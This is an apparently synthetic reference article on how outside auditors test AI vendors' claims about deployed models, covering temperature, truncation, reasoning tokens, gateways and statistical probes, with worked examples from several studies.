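# Third-party auditing of deployed AI models' stated settings and hidden behaviour

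## What vendors state about a deployed model and what an outsider can observe

Third-party auditing of deployed AI models checks, from outside the company that serves a model, whether the model and the service around it match what the company says about them. Companies that sell access to large language models usually do so through an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text and receives text back. Their documentation states which model answers, whether customers can adjust the randomness of its output, whether it generates reasoning before it answers, and what appears on the bill. Researchers who report results for a named model rely on these statements, as do firms that budget by the token (a word or a piece of a word). They cannot look inside the service, and neither can an auditor with developer access (the access any paying API customer gets), who has to work from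 the responses.

### One request and its response

In June 2026, OpenAI's programmers' guide *Reasoning models* included an example in which a customer sends the question "What is the capital of France?" with a model name, an effort setting of "low", and a request for a summary of the model's reasoning. The response contains the answer, "The capital of France is Paris.", with the status "completed" and an empty list where token probabilities could appear. It also contains a short summary to the effect that the question is simple and that the answer might hint at the city's charm.

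A response also includes a usage record. The example in the same OpenAI guide shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, at $10 per million output tokens, and at that price the output would cost about 1.2 cents. About 86 per cent of that cost is for reasoning tokens, which the customer never receives. The customer can read at most the remaining 162 tokens, because the model also generates hidden formatting tokens.

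The customer sees the text, the token counts and the reason the response ended, and can time the delay. Error messages and refusals are also useful evidence. For example, when a safety filter on Anthropic's Claude models declines a request, the response names the policy area involved.

The vendor, meaning the company that publishes the claim under test, keeps everything else out of the customer's view. The customer can't see the model's weights (the numbers set by training that make the model what it is), the software that picks each token, or the full reasoning. The customer also can't see any system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor may place ahead of the customer's text, or the routing, which determines the machine and the copy of the model that handle the request. Even the customer's own words may reach the model in a different order. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that,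 starting with GPT-6.2 (released on 17 November 2026), OpenAI's main API places the customer's top-level instructions after the rest of the input. A customer would have a hard time noticing this from the responses alone.

### How the sampler picks a token

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at each step. A separate piece of software, the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

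p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The formula is known as the softmax. Take a prompt such as "My favourite French city is" and suppose that only three continuations are possible, with scores of 2 for Paris, 1 for Lyon and 0 for Nice.

| Temperature | Paris | Lyon | Nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

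Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the likeliest token, and as T approaches zero the sampler picks Paris every time.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the sampler draws one. With top-k at k = 2, the sampler drops Nice and rescales the other two, so at temperature 1 Paris gets 0.731 and Lyon 0.269. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. At p = 0.9 it keeps Paris and Lyon, which sum to 0.910, and at p = 0.95 it keeps all three. Truncation leaves clearer evidence than temperature does, because a single "Nice" rules out k = 2, while no single answer rules out any temperature above zero.

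An outsider who sees only a model's outputs cannot tell a sharper model from a lower temperature. For example, token scores of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 1 yield the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 0.5. To tell them apart, the outsider needs a reference model, which can be a trusted copy of the claimed model or a trusted endpoint (an address at which a named model answers requests). Some APIs make the comparison much easier by returning log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. AI/ML API, a service that resells access to many models, documents an option for GPT-5.2 that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position with their log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are no longer available for OpenAI's newest models.

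A deployed sampler may also do things the formula omits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, text from three Claude models carries a watermark, a hidden statistical mark of origin. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing when the customer changes the temperature or truncation. That would make sense if Anthropic adds the watermark during sampling, but the release notes do not describe the mechanism.

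### Reasoning tokens and effort settings

Many current models generate text before the answer, in which they break the problem down and try out approaches. OpenAI calls the units of this text reasoning tokens, and Anthropic calls the process thinking. According to OpenAI's reasoning guide as of November 2026, a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. These tokens count toward the output cap a customer sets, so a response can reach the cap before any visible text appears, and the customer still pays. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined.

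The effort setting guides how much a model thinks. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max", and most models accept only some of these levels. No level corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. OpenAI says that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any setting, and Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that this model tends to think more per turn than its predecessor at the same level. Customers of OpenAI's newer models can change the effort partway through a conversation, but the effort field in the response continues to show the original setting. OpenAI documents this, but an auditor who relied on the field would be wrong about the effort in use.

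Customers of either vendor can request a summary of a model's reasoning but cannot get the original. Anthropic may decline requests that press a model to reproduce its original reasoning in the answer.

The simple sampling calculation also doesn't work when a model uses hidden reasoning. The visible answer follows a randomly sampled hidden text, so the share of answers that begin with "Paris" is an average over many hidden texts rather than the softmax of one set of scores.

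### Vendors, hosts and gateways

The company that trained a model may not be the one that answers the request. If a developer has published a model's weights, any firm with the hardware can act as a host, running the model and selling access to it. Anthropic keeps its weights closed but sells Claude Opus 5.5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and the behaviour differs slightly between these services. For example, Amazon Bedrock accepts an older tool for operating a computer that Anthropic's own API rejects.

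A gateway passes customers' requests to vendors or hosts and may alter them. OpenRouter, one such gateway, announced that from 22 June 2026 it would translate its customers' effort setting into Anthropic's equivalent for Claude 4.6 and newer models. It said it had previously ignored the setting, so earlier comparisons of effort levels on those models through OpenRouter did not measure the setting's effect. The customer's own software can also alter requests. For example, a programming library from Vercel removes the temperature setting from requests to GPT-6 and later models before sending them. An auditor who finds a discrepancy therefore has to work out whether it came from the customer's software, the gateway, the host or the vendor.

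### What the vendors currently claim

Anthropic has tightened its rules on sampling settings. In August 2025, according to its *Release Notes*, customers of Claude Opus 4.1 could set either temperature or top-p, but not both. A year later, Anthropic stated in its migration guide for Claude Opus 5 that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error. In the reference for its Ruby library, Anthropic says that models released after Claude Opus 4.6, which include Opus 5.5, do not accept top-k or support setting top-p. It is fair to infer from the rule for Opus 5 that the temperature of Opus 5.5 is fixed as well.

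OpenAI tells customers of GPT-6.2 to leave out temperature, top-p and log-probabilities. For the GPT-6 family, its *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove them unless effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still accept "none", so customers can use the three parameters on those models at that setting.

The dates below are those on which the documentation stood as described.

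| Model | Claim | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Customers cannot disable thinking; a request that tries returns an error | Anthropic, 28 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Responses omit the text of the thinking by default | Anthropic, 28 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error | Anthropic, 31 August 2026 |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | The API does not return raw reasoning | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 |
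| OpenAI's reasoning models | OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The API rejects requests that set effort to "none" | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Customers must omit temperature, top-p and log-probability settings | OpenAI, 25 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 family | The same settings must go unless effort is "none" | OpenAI, 25 November 2026 |

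The dates matter because vendors rewrite these pages. OpenAI's June 2026 guide described reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation as discarded, but by November the GPT-5.6 models kept it by default.

### Which claims an outsider can test

Some of these claims rule out a particular response, so a single such response refutes them. If Claude Opus 5.5 answers a request that disables thinking, Anthropic's statement is false. An answer from GPT-6.2 Astra at effort "none", or thinking text returned under the default setting, would likewise refute the corresponding claim. Such tests cost very little, but a pass is limited evidence. An error message, for example, shows only that the API checks a field in the request, not what the model does with the requests that get through.

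Observation can support the claim that thinking is always on but can hardly refute it. Anthropic describes the thinking as adaptive and says only that a response *can* start with it, so an instant reply to an easy question doesn't contradict the claim. OpenAI's description of effort is similarly loose, and almost any single result fits it. Delays and token counts that rise with the setting over many prompts are consistent with the description, while the absence of such a trend would give an auditor good reason to doubt it. Billing is even harder to check. Customers can compare the number of reasoning tokens with the price and the delay, but they can't count the tokens themselves because they never receive the text.

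Some vendor statements describe things that need not affect a model's responses. OpenAI says that its systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment in the background and raise alerts where necessary. A customer whose traffic triggers no alert gets the same answers whether or not the monitor is running. Someone who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning cannot judge whether the summary is faithful to the original. If a vendor replaced a model's weights with others that gave the same probabilities on every prompt, no number of requests would reveal the change. Settling such questions requires audit access, meaning access beyond what a paying customer gets.

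Claims about which model answers, at what temperature, and whether it has changed are different again, because they predict how often each answer will appear. OpenAI says in its description of GPT-6 Astra that customers can lock in a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, to keep its behaviour consistent. Because the sampler draws at random, even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to ask whether two sets of answers plausibly come from the same source. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI repaired an image-encoding fault that had weakened GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on visual tasks, without renaming either model.

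An auditor can treat the vendor's claim as a statistical hypothesis. The auditor assumes that the claim is true, works out how often each possible result would then occur, and flags the endpoint if the actual result would be very rare. The quality of such a test is described by its false-alarm rate, which is the probability that it flags an endpoint that matches the claim, and its power, which is the probability that it flags one that departs from the claim.

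In the three-city example, suppose that the model answers without hidden reasoning, that its vendor claims a temperature of 1, and that the auditor knows the scores from a reference model. The auditor sends the prompt ten times and flags the endpoint if all ten answers are "Paris". An honest endpoint is flagged only 1.7 per cent of the time, but an endpoint running at 0.5 is flagged only 24 per cent of the time, so the test misses about three in four such endpoints. If the auditor instead sends 100 requests and flags 75 or more answers of "Paris", the false-alarm rate is about 4 per cent and the test detects a temperature of 0.5 more than 99 per cent of the time. It detects a temperature of 0.9 only about 14 per cent of the time, so a pass is weak evidence against small departures from the claimed setting. An auditor who runs this 100-request test once on each of fifty honest endpoints should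 expect to wrongly flag two of them.

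## Checking whether a setting is accepted, rejected or ignored

In the three-city example, the auditor needed scores from a reference model to know how often "Paris" should appear. An auditor doesn't need a reference model to check only whether the temperature setting has any effect. They can send the endpoint the same prompt repeatedly at a low temperature and at a high one. If the setting reaches the sampler, the answers will vary more at the high temperature.

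### What can happen to a setting

An endpoint may apply a setting, reject the request because of it, or accept the request and ignore the setting. A gateway or the customer's own software may also remove the setting before the request reaches the model. The table shows what an auditor sees in each case after requesting temperatures of 0 and 1. HTTP 200 and HTTP 400 are the standard web codes for a successful request and a faulty one.

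| What happens to the temperature setting | Response code | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint honours it | 200 | Nearly always the same at 0, varied at 1 |
| The endpoint rejects it | 400 | None, only an error message |
| The endpoint ignores it | 200 | Equally varied at 0 and 1 |
| A gateway or library removes it | 200 | Equally varied at 0 and 1 |

An endpoint that ignores temperature and a gateway that removes it look the same to the customer. To tell them apart, the auditor can send the same request straight to the vendor. If the vendor rejects the request but the gateway answers it, the gateway either changed the request or sent it to a different host. If both return equally varied answers, the auditor can't tell whether the gateway forwarded the setting.

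Rejection is the easiest outcome to confirm, provided the auditor sends a non-default value. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 5 covers only non-default values, so a request at the default temperature may succeed without testing the rule. The request's other settings also matter because some GPT-6 models accept a temperature only at effort "none".

Sometimes a gateway replaces a value instead of removing it. For Claude models older than 4.6, OpenRouter changes the effort levels "xhigh" and "max" to "high". An auditor who compared "high" with "max" on these models would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that effort has no effect. Comparing values that are far apart, such as "low" and "high", is a better test.

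A vendor may also honour a setting but define it differently from its competitors. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems through OpenRouter, initially capping output at 8,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the cap in three of six pilot calls because its hidden reasoning tokens counted towards the limit. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent sometimes returned more than 20,000 tokens under the same cap and still finished normally, because its reasoning tokens did not count. Anyone who checked only Grok's token total would have wrongly concluded that the endpoint ignored the cap. Hosts also set their own limits. One host of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, stopped responses at about 4,000 tokens even when the customer requested a higher cap.

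### A probe for temperature

The following probe costs about 200 short requests.

1. Choose a prompt with many valid one-word answers, such as "Name an animal. Reply with one word." Send it about twenty times at the default temperature and keep it only if the answers vary. Note the commonest answer.
2. Turn hidden reasoning off if the model allows it, and keep every other setting fixed. Start a new conversation for each request.
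3. Send the prompt 100 times at a requested temperature of 0 and 100 times at 1, in shuffled order.
4. Save the response code, the answer and, where the response names it, the host. Count how often the commonest answer appears at each temperature.

Shuffling protects the comparison from changes in the service during the run. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) studied how well models trace faults from written reports. It first tested two versions of the reports two days apart, so a change in the served model could have explained the difference between them. It then repeated both versions in a single shuffled run of 40,278 calls and got almost the same results.

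The requests at temperature 1 also guard against a false pass. If a gateway stores answers and reuses them for identical requests, the answers at temperature 0 will all match even when the model ignores the setting. The answers at temperature 1 would then match too, and the auditor would notice.

Suppose that the commonest answer appears 61 times in 100 at a requested temperature of 0 and 58 times in 100 at 1. The difference between the two shares is 0.03, and its standard error is

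sqrt(0.61 × 0.39/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) = 0.069

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about -0.11 to 0.17. An endpoint that applied the requested zero would return the most common answer nearly 100 times, making the difference about 0.42. That is far outside the interval, so the auditor can conclude that the zero did not take effect.

The auditor cannot conclude that the setting had no effect. Suppose that the other 42 answers at temperature 1 were all the same word, and that the endpoint lowered its temperature only to 0.5 when asked for 0. The most common answer's share would then be about 0.66, which is 0.08 higher than at temperature 1 and well inside the interval. To detect a difference that small four times out of five, the auditor would need about 640 requests at each setting, and would still have the separate problem of estimating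 the temperature actually in use.

An in-between result can also come from a mixture of hosts. As Akimitsu notes, OpenRouter spreads requests for one model across several hosts by default. If half the requests at temperature 0 went to a host that applies the setting and half to one that ignores it, the most common answer would appear about 79 times in 100. The setting would seem to be partly effective, although neither host applies it partly. The auditor should therefore test one host at a time. When Akimitsu tried to assign each model to a named host, OpenRouter found no matching endpoint and the calls failed. He excluded unsuitable hosts instead, and an auditor could likewise exclude all hosts but one.

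### When "no difference" means something

A probe that finds no difference is informative only if it would probably have found one on an endpoint that honours the setting. Suppose the auditor chose a prompt to which the model gives the same answer 97 per cent of the time at temperature 1. An endpoint that honours temperature would score about 100 at temperature 0 and 97 at temperature 1, a gap that chance could easily produce. The auditor would find no difference whether the endpoint honoured the setting or ignored it. The first step of the probe therefore discards prompts with predictable answers.

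The same issue affects the largest published check of this kind among these studies. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) probed 36 OpenRouter endpoints serving two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, to set aside unusual endpoints before testing for model substitution. The probe used 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1, looked at the first 16 tokens of each response, and applied Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference in counts would be if the setting had no effect. An endpoint passed if that probability was below 5 per cent.

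Six of the 36 endpoints failed, and the paper lists them as ignoring temperature. Five of the six were among the 15 Gemma endpoints in the probe. The hosts are a more likely cause than the gateway, OpenRouter. Every request went through OpenRouter, so it could in principle have dropped the setting, but most endpoints for the same two models passed.

A pass in this probe is stronger evidence than a failure. An endpoint that ignores temperature has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that an endpoint that applies it will fail depends on the prompts. Suppose an auditor sends each of 20 prompts twice at each temperature and counts how many give the same opening both times. If all 20 pairs of openings match at temperature 0, at least five must differ at temperature 1 to reach the 5 per cent threshold. If each pair has a 50 per cent chance of differing at temperature 1, an endpoint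 that applies the setting passes about 99 per cent of the time. If the chance is only 20 per cent, it passes 37 per cent of the time. The openings are only 16 tokens long, and a stock phrase may use up most of them before the answers can diverge.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the token with the highest score, because the scores can change slightly between runs. Computers round results to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001.

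A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind. Hosts usually process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the hardware divides and orders the sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. This changes the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied, but each token affects those that follow, so one change can make the rest of the response completely different.

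Someone who controls the hardware can avoid the problem. When Mei and her colleagues' method scores responses on the auditor's own machine, it processes them one at a time with deterministic GPU routines, and repeated runs of *API-TAIL* match to the last bit. An API customer can't control how the provider batches requests or which GPU routines it uses.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how repeatable a commercial model is at temperature 0. They asked 205 models to count identical letters in sequences of increasing length and found the length at which each model starts to miscount. They then repeated the measurement five times near that length on ten of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at temperature 0, and the other nine offer no control over temperature.

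On Sonnet 4.6, the five runs were either all right or all wrong at 83 per cent of the lengths. Independent random draws with the same accuracy would have agreed at 87 per cent, so setting the temperature to 0 did not visibly improve repeatability. This is only one model, and near the point of failure a right and a wrong count may be almost tied, which makes disagreement more likely there than on an easy question. The result would also look the same if something on the route to the model had dropped the setting. Still, it fits with Akimitsu's pilot, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash at temperature 0 gave the same answer on most repeated problems but not all. He lists that model among those that apply the temperature setting.

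Varied answers at temperature 0 are weak evidence that an endpoint ignores the setting. Akimitsu sent the same prompt to DeepSeek R1 twice at temperature 0. The final answers matched, but the derivations differed, and the number of reasoning tokens differed by about 13 per cent. He took this as the behaviour DeepSeek's documentation predicts, since it says that setting the temperature "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect".

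The route's two calls gave different outputs at a requested temperature of 0. The route may have ignored the temperature, but a tiny rounding difference early in a long derivation could also have caused this. Matching outputs would also have been inconclusive. On the one-word prompt above, two random answers at temperature 1 would agree at least a third of the time. To learn whether the setting mattered, Akimitsu would have needed repeated calls at a second temperature.

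DeepSeek's documentation also may not apply to this test, because it describes DeepSeek's own API. When Akimitsu checked OpenRouter's listing three weeks earlier, the only hosts for R1 were Azure and Novita. A host that runs an open-weight model chooses its own sampling software, and may apply a setting that the developer's API ignores.

Dai and Fan make a similar inference about a reseller of Claude models. They repeated one request eight times at temperature 0, got two different answers, and concluded that the reseller's route had no temperature control. Their own result for Sonnet 4.6 undermines that reasoning, so the eight requests do not establish the conclusion. It may well be right anyway, since the operator later confirmed that an Opus-class model was answering, and recent Opus models do not let customers set the temperature.

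Rounding is much less likely to affect the one-word probe. In the worked example, the most common answer had a share of 58 per cent at temperature 1, so the next most common had at most 42 per cent. If each answer is a single token, the most common one's score is higher by at least ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. If the endpoint had applied the zero temperature setting, rounding would have had to reverse that difference in 39 of 100 requests to produce the observed result, which is very unlikely.

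The argument doesn't apply to a model that reasons before it answers. Small differences early in long hidden reasoning can change the final word even when the endpoint applies the zero temperature, so the auditor can't expect the most common answer to appear nearly 100 times. A clear difference between the results at the two temperatures would still show that the setting has an effect, but the lack of one would be hard to interpret without a reference model.

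### One model, several routes

Of the 205 models in the Dai and Fan catalogue, 33 no longer let customers control the temperature. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family account for 27 of these, all of which reject the setting. The other six are five Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, and one Google model. Three of the 33 accept a temperature but ignore it, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

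The entry for Claude Opus 5 conflicts with Anthropic's rule that non-default values return an error. Dai and Fan cite migration documentation for the Anthropic models they describe as ignoring the setting, so the label doesn't come from a test like the one above. OpenRouter's guide similarly says that OpenRouter silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Claude Opus 4.7 and that the request still succeeds.

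Anthropic and OpenRouter could both be right, even about the same model. A customer who sends a temperature of 0 directly to Anthropic may get an error. If the customer sends the same request through OpenRouter, the gateway can remove the temperature and pass on a request that Anthropic accepts. The customer then gets a normal answer and no sign that the temperature was removed. Engineers call this kind of adjustment normalisation. It keeps a program written for many models from breaking when one of them stops accepting a setting.

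Akimitsu reports that on 17 June 2026 he sent a request to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter with a temperature of 1.5. OpenRouter returned HTTP 200 and a normal answer of six output tokens, and billed 29 reasoning tokens. He says the same request sent directly to OpenAI returns HTTP 400. He does not describe testing this, but he cites Microsoft's documentation for the same models on Azure, which lists temperature as unsupported.

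If the direct request does fail, OpenRouter must have altered or removed the temperature, because the model could not otherwise have answered. The successful call alone would not show this, because a six-token answer can look normal even when the endpoint applies a temperature of 1.5. A stronger test would send the request by both routes on the same day and then run the 200-request probe on the route that accepts it.

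Silent removal of a setting can affect research results. Akimitsu requested temperature 0 for all 38 models and measured how often each gave the same answer over five runs. He acknowledges that the setting did not apply to the OpenAI reasoning models, which ran at their internal default. If one of them is less consistent than Gemini 2.0 Flash, part of the gap may come from the sampling settings rather than the models. Arslan took a simpler approach, leaving temperature out of his requests to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 and recording "provider default" in his table of settings. He noted that GPT-5 did not accept the parameter on the endpoint he used.

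An auditor could check the Anthropic and OpenRouter statements separately. If Claude Opus 5 answered even one direct request at temperature 0, Anthropic's statement would be false. To test OpenRouter's statement, the auditor would send the 200 requests to Claude Opus 4.7 through the gateway, where reasoning stays off unless the customer enables it. An error would contradict the guide. The guide would also be contradicted if the most common answer appeared almost every time at temperature 0 but only about half the time at 1, because the temperature would then be reaching the sampler.

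## Estimating sampling settings from the outputs

Sending a prompt at two temperatures shows whether the setting has an effect, but not which temperature the endpoint used. An auditor with a reference model can estimate that temperature, and detect truncation, by counting how often different tokens appear.

### Temperature from two token counts

Take two tokens, i and j, that can both follow a prompt. Their softmax probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

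ln(p_i/p_j) = (z_i - z_j)/T

At temperature 1, the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities is z_i - z_j, the difference between their logits, which the auditor can get from the reference model. The endpoint's temperature is therefore the reference model's log-ratio at temperature 1 divided by the log-ratio in the endpoint's answers.

Suppose that the reference gives four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and that the endpoint returns the first two 800 and 200 times. The reference log-ratio is ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.693 and the observed one is ln(800/200) = 1.386, so

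T = 0.693/1.386 = 0.5

The observed log-ratio has a standard error of sqrt(1/800 + 1/200) = 0.079 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.231 to 1.541. Dividing 0.693 by each end of the interval gives a temperature between about 0.45 and 0.56.

Two tokens usually yield some temperature even when the reference is the wrong model, so the auditor should check the result with a third. If the third token appears about 18 times for every 800 appearances of the first, that pair gives ln(0.60/0.09)/ln(800/18), which is again 0.5. If different pairs give clearly different temperatures, the endpoint differs from the reference in something other than temperature.

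The two tokens should both be common and have clearly different probabilities. If their probabilities are nearly equal, the log-ratio is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies chance errors. High temperatures are also harder to estimate precisely. At temperature 1, a thousand answers would split about 667 to 333, and the interval would run from 0.84 to 1.23. Narrowing it to about ±0.05 would take roughly 14,000 answers.

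### Truncation from missing tokens

To detect truncation, the auditor looks for tokens that would be expected to appear but did not. Without truncation, a token of probability 0.01 is absent from 500 samples with probability 0.99^500 = 0.0066. The auditor needs to estimate the temperature first, because a low temperature also makes rare tokens rarer. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the fourth token's probability from 0.01 to about 0.0002. It would then be absent from 500 samples about 90 per cent of the time, even without truncation.

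Truncation also raises the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. In the three-city example, Paris has a probability of 0.665 in the reference and 0.731 under top-p at 0.9. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.91, the combined reference probability of Paris and Lyon, the two cities kept. Any p above 0.665 and up to 0.910 would have kept the same two cities, so one prompt gives only a range for p, which more prompts can narrow.

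To tell top-k from top-p, the auditor compares a flat prompt, where many answers are about equally likely, with a peaked one, where a few answers take most of the probability. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens on both, while top-p keeps many on the flat prompt and few on the peaked one. For example, with top-k at k = 3, the endpoint returns three different answers both to a flat prompt with 100 equally likely answers and to the four-token prompt above. With top-p at 0.9, it returns 90 different answers to the flat prompt and two to the four-token prompt.

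This test works only if the peaked prompt has more possible answers than k. If k were 20 and the peaked prompt had only four possible answers, the endpoint would return 20 different answers to the flat prompt but four to the peaked one, and the auditor might mistake top-k for top-p.

Sometimes the missing tokens are common ones. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the sampler from picking the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some customers who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply.

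### The first methods and their results

Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, one of two groups that developed these methods at about the same time, published *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* in 2023. They estimated k from the number of different words an endpoint returned. In each round, they sent one prompt for random nouns and another for random adverbs, 100 times each. They stopped when both prompts had produced the same number of different words and the rarest word from each had appeared at least twice, or after 32 rounds. They tested this on four open models, with 100 values of k between 1 and 500 for each. Depending on the model, the estimate was within 5 of the true k in 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

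To estimate p, they used prompts with a small set of natural answers, such as "She came to visit in the month of". They sampled each of two prompts 3,000 times and counted the distinct answers. For each prompt, they then took the same number of most likely answers from a reference model and added up their probabilities. The average of the two totals was the estimate of p. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as both the reference and the tested model, 93 per cent of the estimates were within 0.05 of the true p. When the tested model was GPT-3 Davinci, a larger OpenAI model, and the reference was still GPT-2, 23 per cent were that close. Using Davinci as the reference raised this to 51 per cent but lowered the figure for GPT-2 to 8 per cent.

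The test for telling top-k from top-p compared counts from the adverb prompt, which has about 500 possible answers, and the month prompt, which has 13. The two counts differed clearly on systems that used top-p, except near the extreme values of p. The experiment did not include systems that used top-k, so it doesn't show how often a large k would be mistaken for top-p.

They also tried to estimate p for ChatGPT, the only production system with unknown settings that either group tested. Since they had no reference for ChatGPT, they used whichever of five GPT-3 versions best matched its answers. Four prompts gave estimates of 0.84, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. One prompt asked for the roll of a twenty-sided die, and ChatGPT returned only 14 of the 20 numbers.

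Chance doesn't explain the missing numbers. Ippolito and colleagues sent the die prompt 115 times, and a fair die would miss any given number in only 0.3 per cent of such runs. But the model may have assigned much higher probabilities to some numbers than others, as language models often do. A temperature below 1 would also have made the less likely numbers rarer, and the method did not account for that possibility. They acknowledge that they could not validate their estimate of 0.81. Their results show that ChatGPT's answers were less varied than expected, but not that its sampler used top-p.

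*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) covers more settings, including temperature. It also covers greedy search, which always takes the likeliest next token, and beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the one that is likeliest as a whole. Neither method involves a random draw. The paper's procedure has six stages.

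| Stage | Question | Evidence | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the endpoint sample at random? | Answers to a repeated prompt differ | No separate experiment |
| 2 | If not, is it greedy or beam search? | Under beam search, earlier words may change as the output gets longer | Correct on 1,000 simulated APIs |
| 3 | What is the temperature? | The ratio formula above | 0.85 estimated as 0.857 |
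| 4 | Is top-k the last step? | Several prompts give the same number of different tokens | 700 requests for k = 30; 8,000 for k = 100 |
| 5 | Does it use top-p? | Reference probability divided by observed share is not 1 | 0.90 estimated as 0.899 |
| 6 | Does top-k come before top-p? | The stage 5 ratio varies between prompts | k = 40 and p = 0.80 estimated as 35 and 0.833 |

An auditor can estimate temperature before estimating truncation, because truncation multiplies the probabilities of all the remaining tokens by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Naseh and colleagues found that 1,000 requests were too few for a good temperature estimate but 10,000 could be enough, which fits the calculation above. Detecting truncation takes more requests at lower temperatures. For k = 100, the team used 20,000 requests at a temperature of 0.8 and 8,000 at 1.

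The procedure identified the right combination of methods on all 100 simulated APIs in the final test. The researchers had configured every test system themselves, so the results show that the method works when the reference is good, but they don't show how any commercial service was set up. Some tests did run through OpenAI's API for GPT-3, where the researchers noticed that when a customer set both temperature and top-p, only the temperature took effect.

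The first stage needs care on today's endpoints, since answers can vary even at temperature 0. Extra randomness also distorts the later estimates. When Naseh and colleagues tested a possible defence for vendors by replacing a tenth of the tokens with other likely ones, the estimate for a temperature of 0.8 rose to 0.92.

### What later API changes removed

GPT-3's API returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so Naseh and colleagues could get their reference from the service they were testing. Ippolito and colleagues built their GPT-3 reference by turning truncation off and sampling each prompt 1,000 times. Neither approach works on the newest closed models, because their APIs restrict sampling settings and log-probabilities.

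*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did not provide log-probabilities as of January 2025. It instead samples the same context repeatedly and counts how often each token appears. This gives the probabilities after the sampler has acted, so an auditor can't use them to work out what the sampler did.

Chat models also made it harder to get a single token that directly continues the customer's text, so Ippolito and colleagues had to reword their ChatGPT prompts as instructions to write one word. The ratio formula is now most useful for testing hosts of open-weight models, because the auditor can run the published weights to calculate the reference probabilities directly.

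### Estimates from whole texts

More recent methods use every token in a response instead of only the first. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, looks for the temperature at which the reference model would have been most likely to produce the whole text. This is the value of T that satisfies

sum of z_observed = sum of E[z | T]

where the sums run over all positions in the text. The left side adds up the scores of the tokens that appeared, and the right side adds up the average scores expected at temperature T. A text made up largely of high-scoring tokens gets a low estimate.

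He used small and medium-sized models to generate ten 200-token texts at each of several temperatures from near 0 to 2.4. When the same model generated and scored the text, most estimates in the middle of the range were close to the true temperature. At low temperatures, different settings often produced the same text, so he could not tell them apart. The estimates were also off at high temperatures, but he could not explain why.

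Using a different reference model made the estimates less reliable. Models from the Qwen family estimated one another's temperatures fairly well, but DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) often overestimated them. For some pairs of models, the estimate had little or no relation to the true temperature.

An auditor who also knows the random seed, the number that determines the sampler's random draws, can run a much stricter test. Many samplers choose a token by adding random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each candidate token's score and taking the highest total. With the seed and the model's weights, the auditor can recreate the noise and work out which token should have come next. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the provider and auditor used the same settings.

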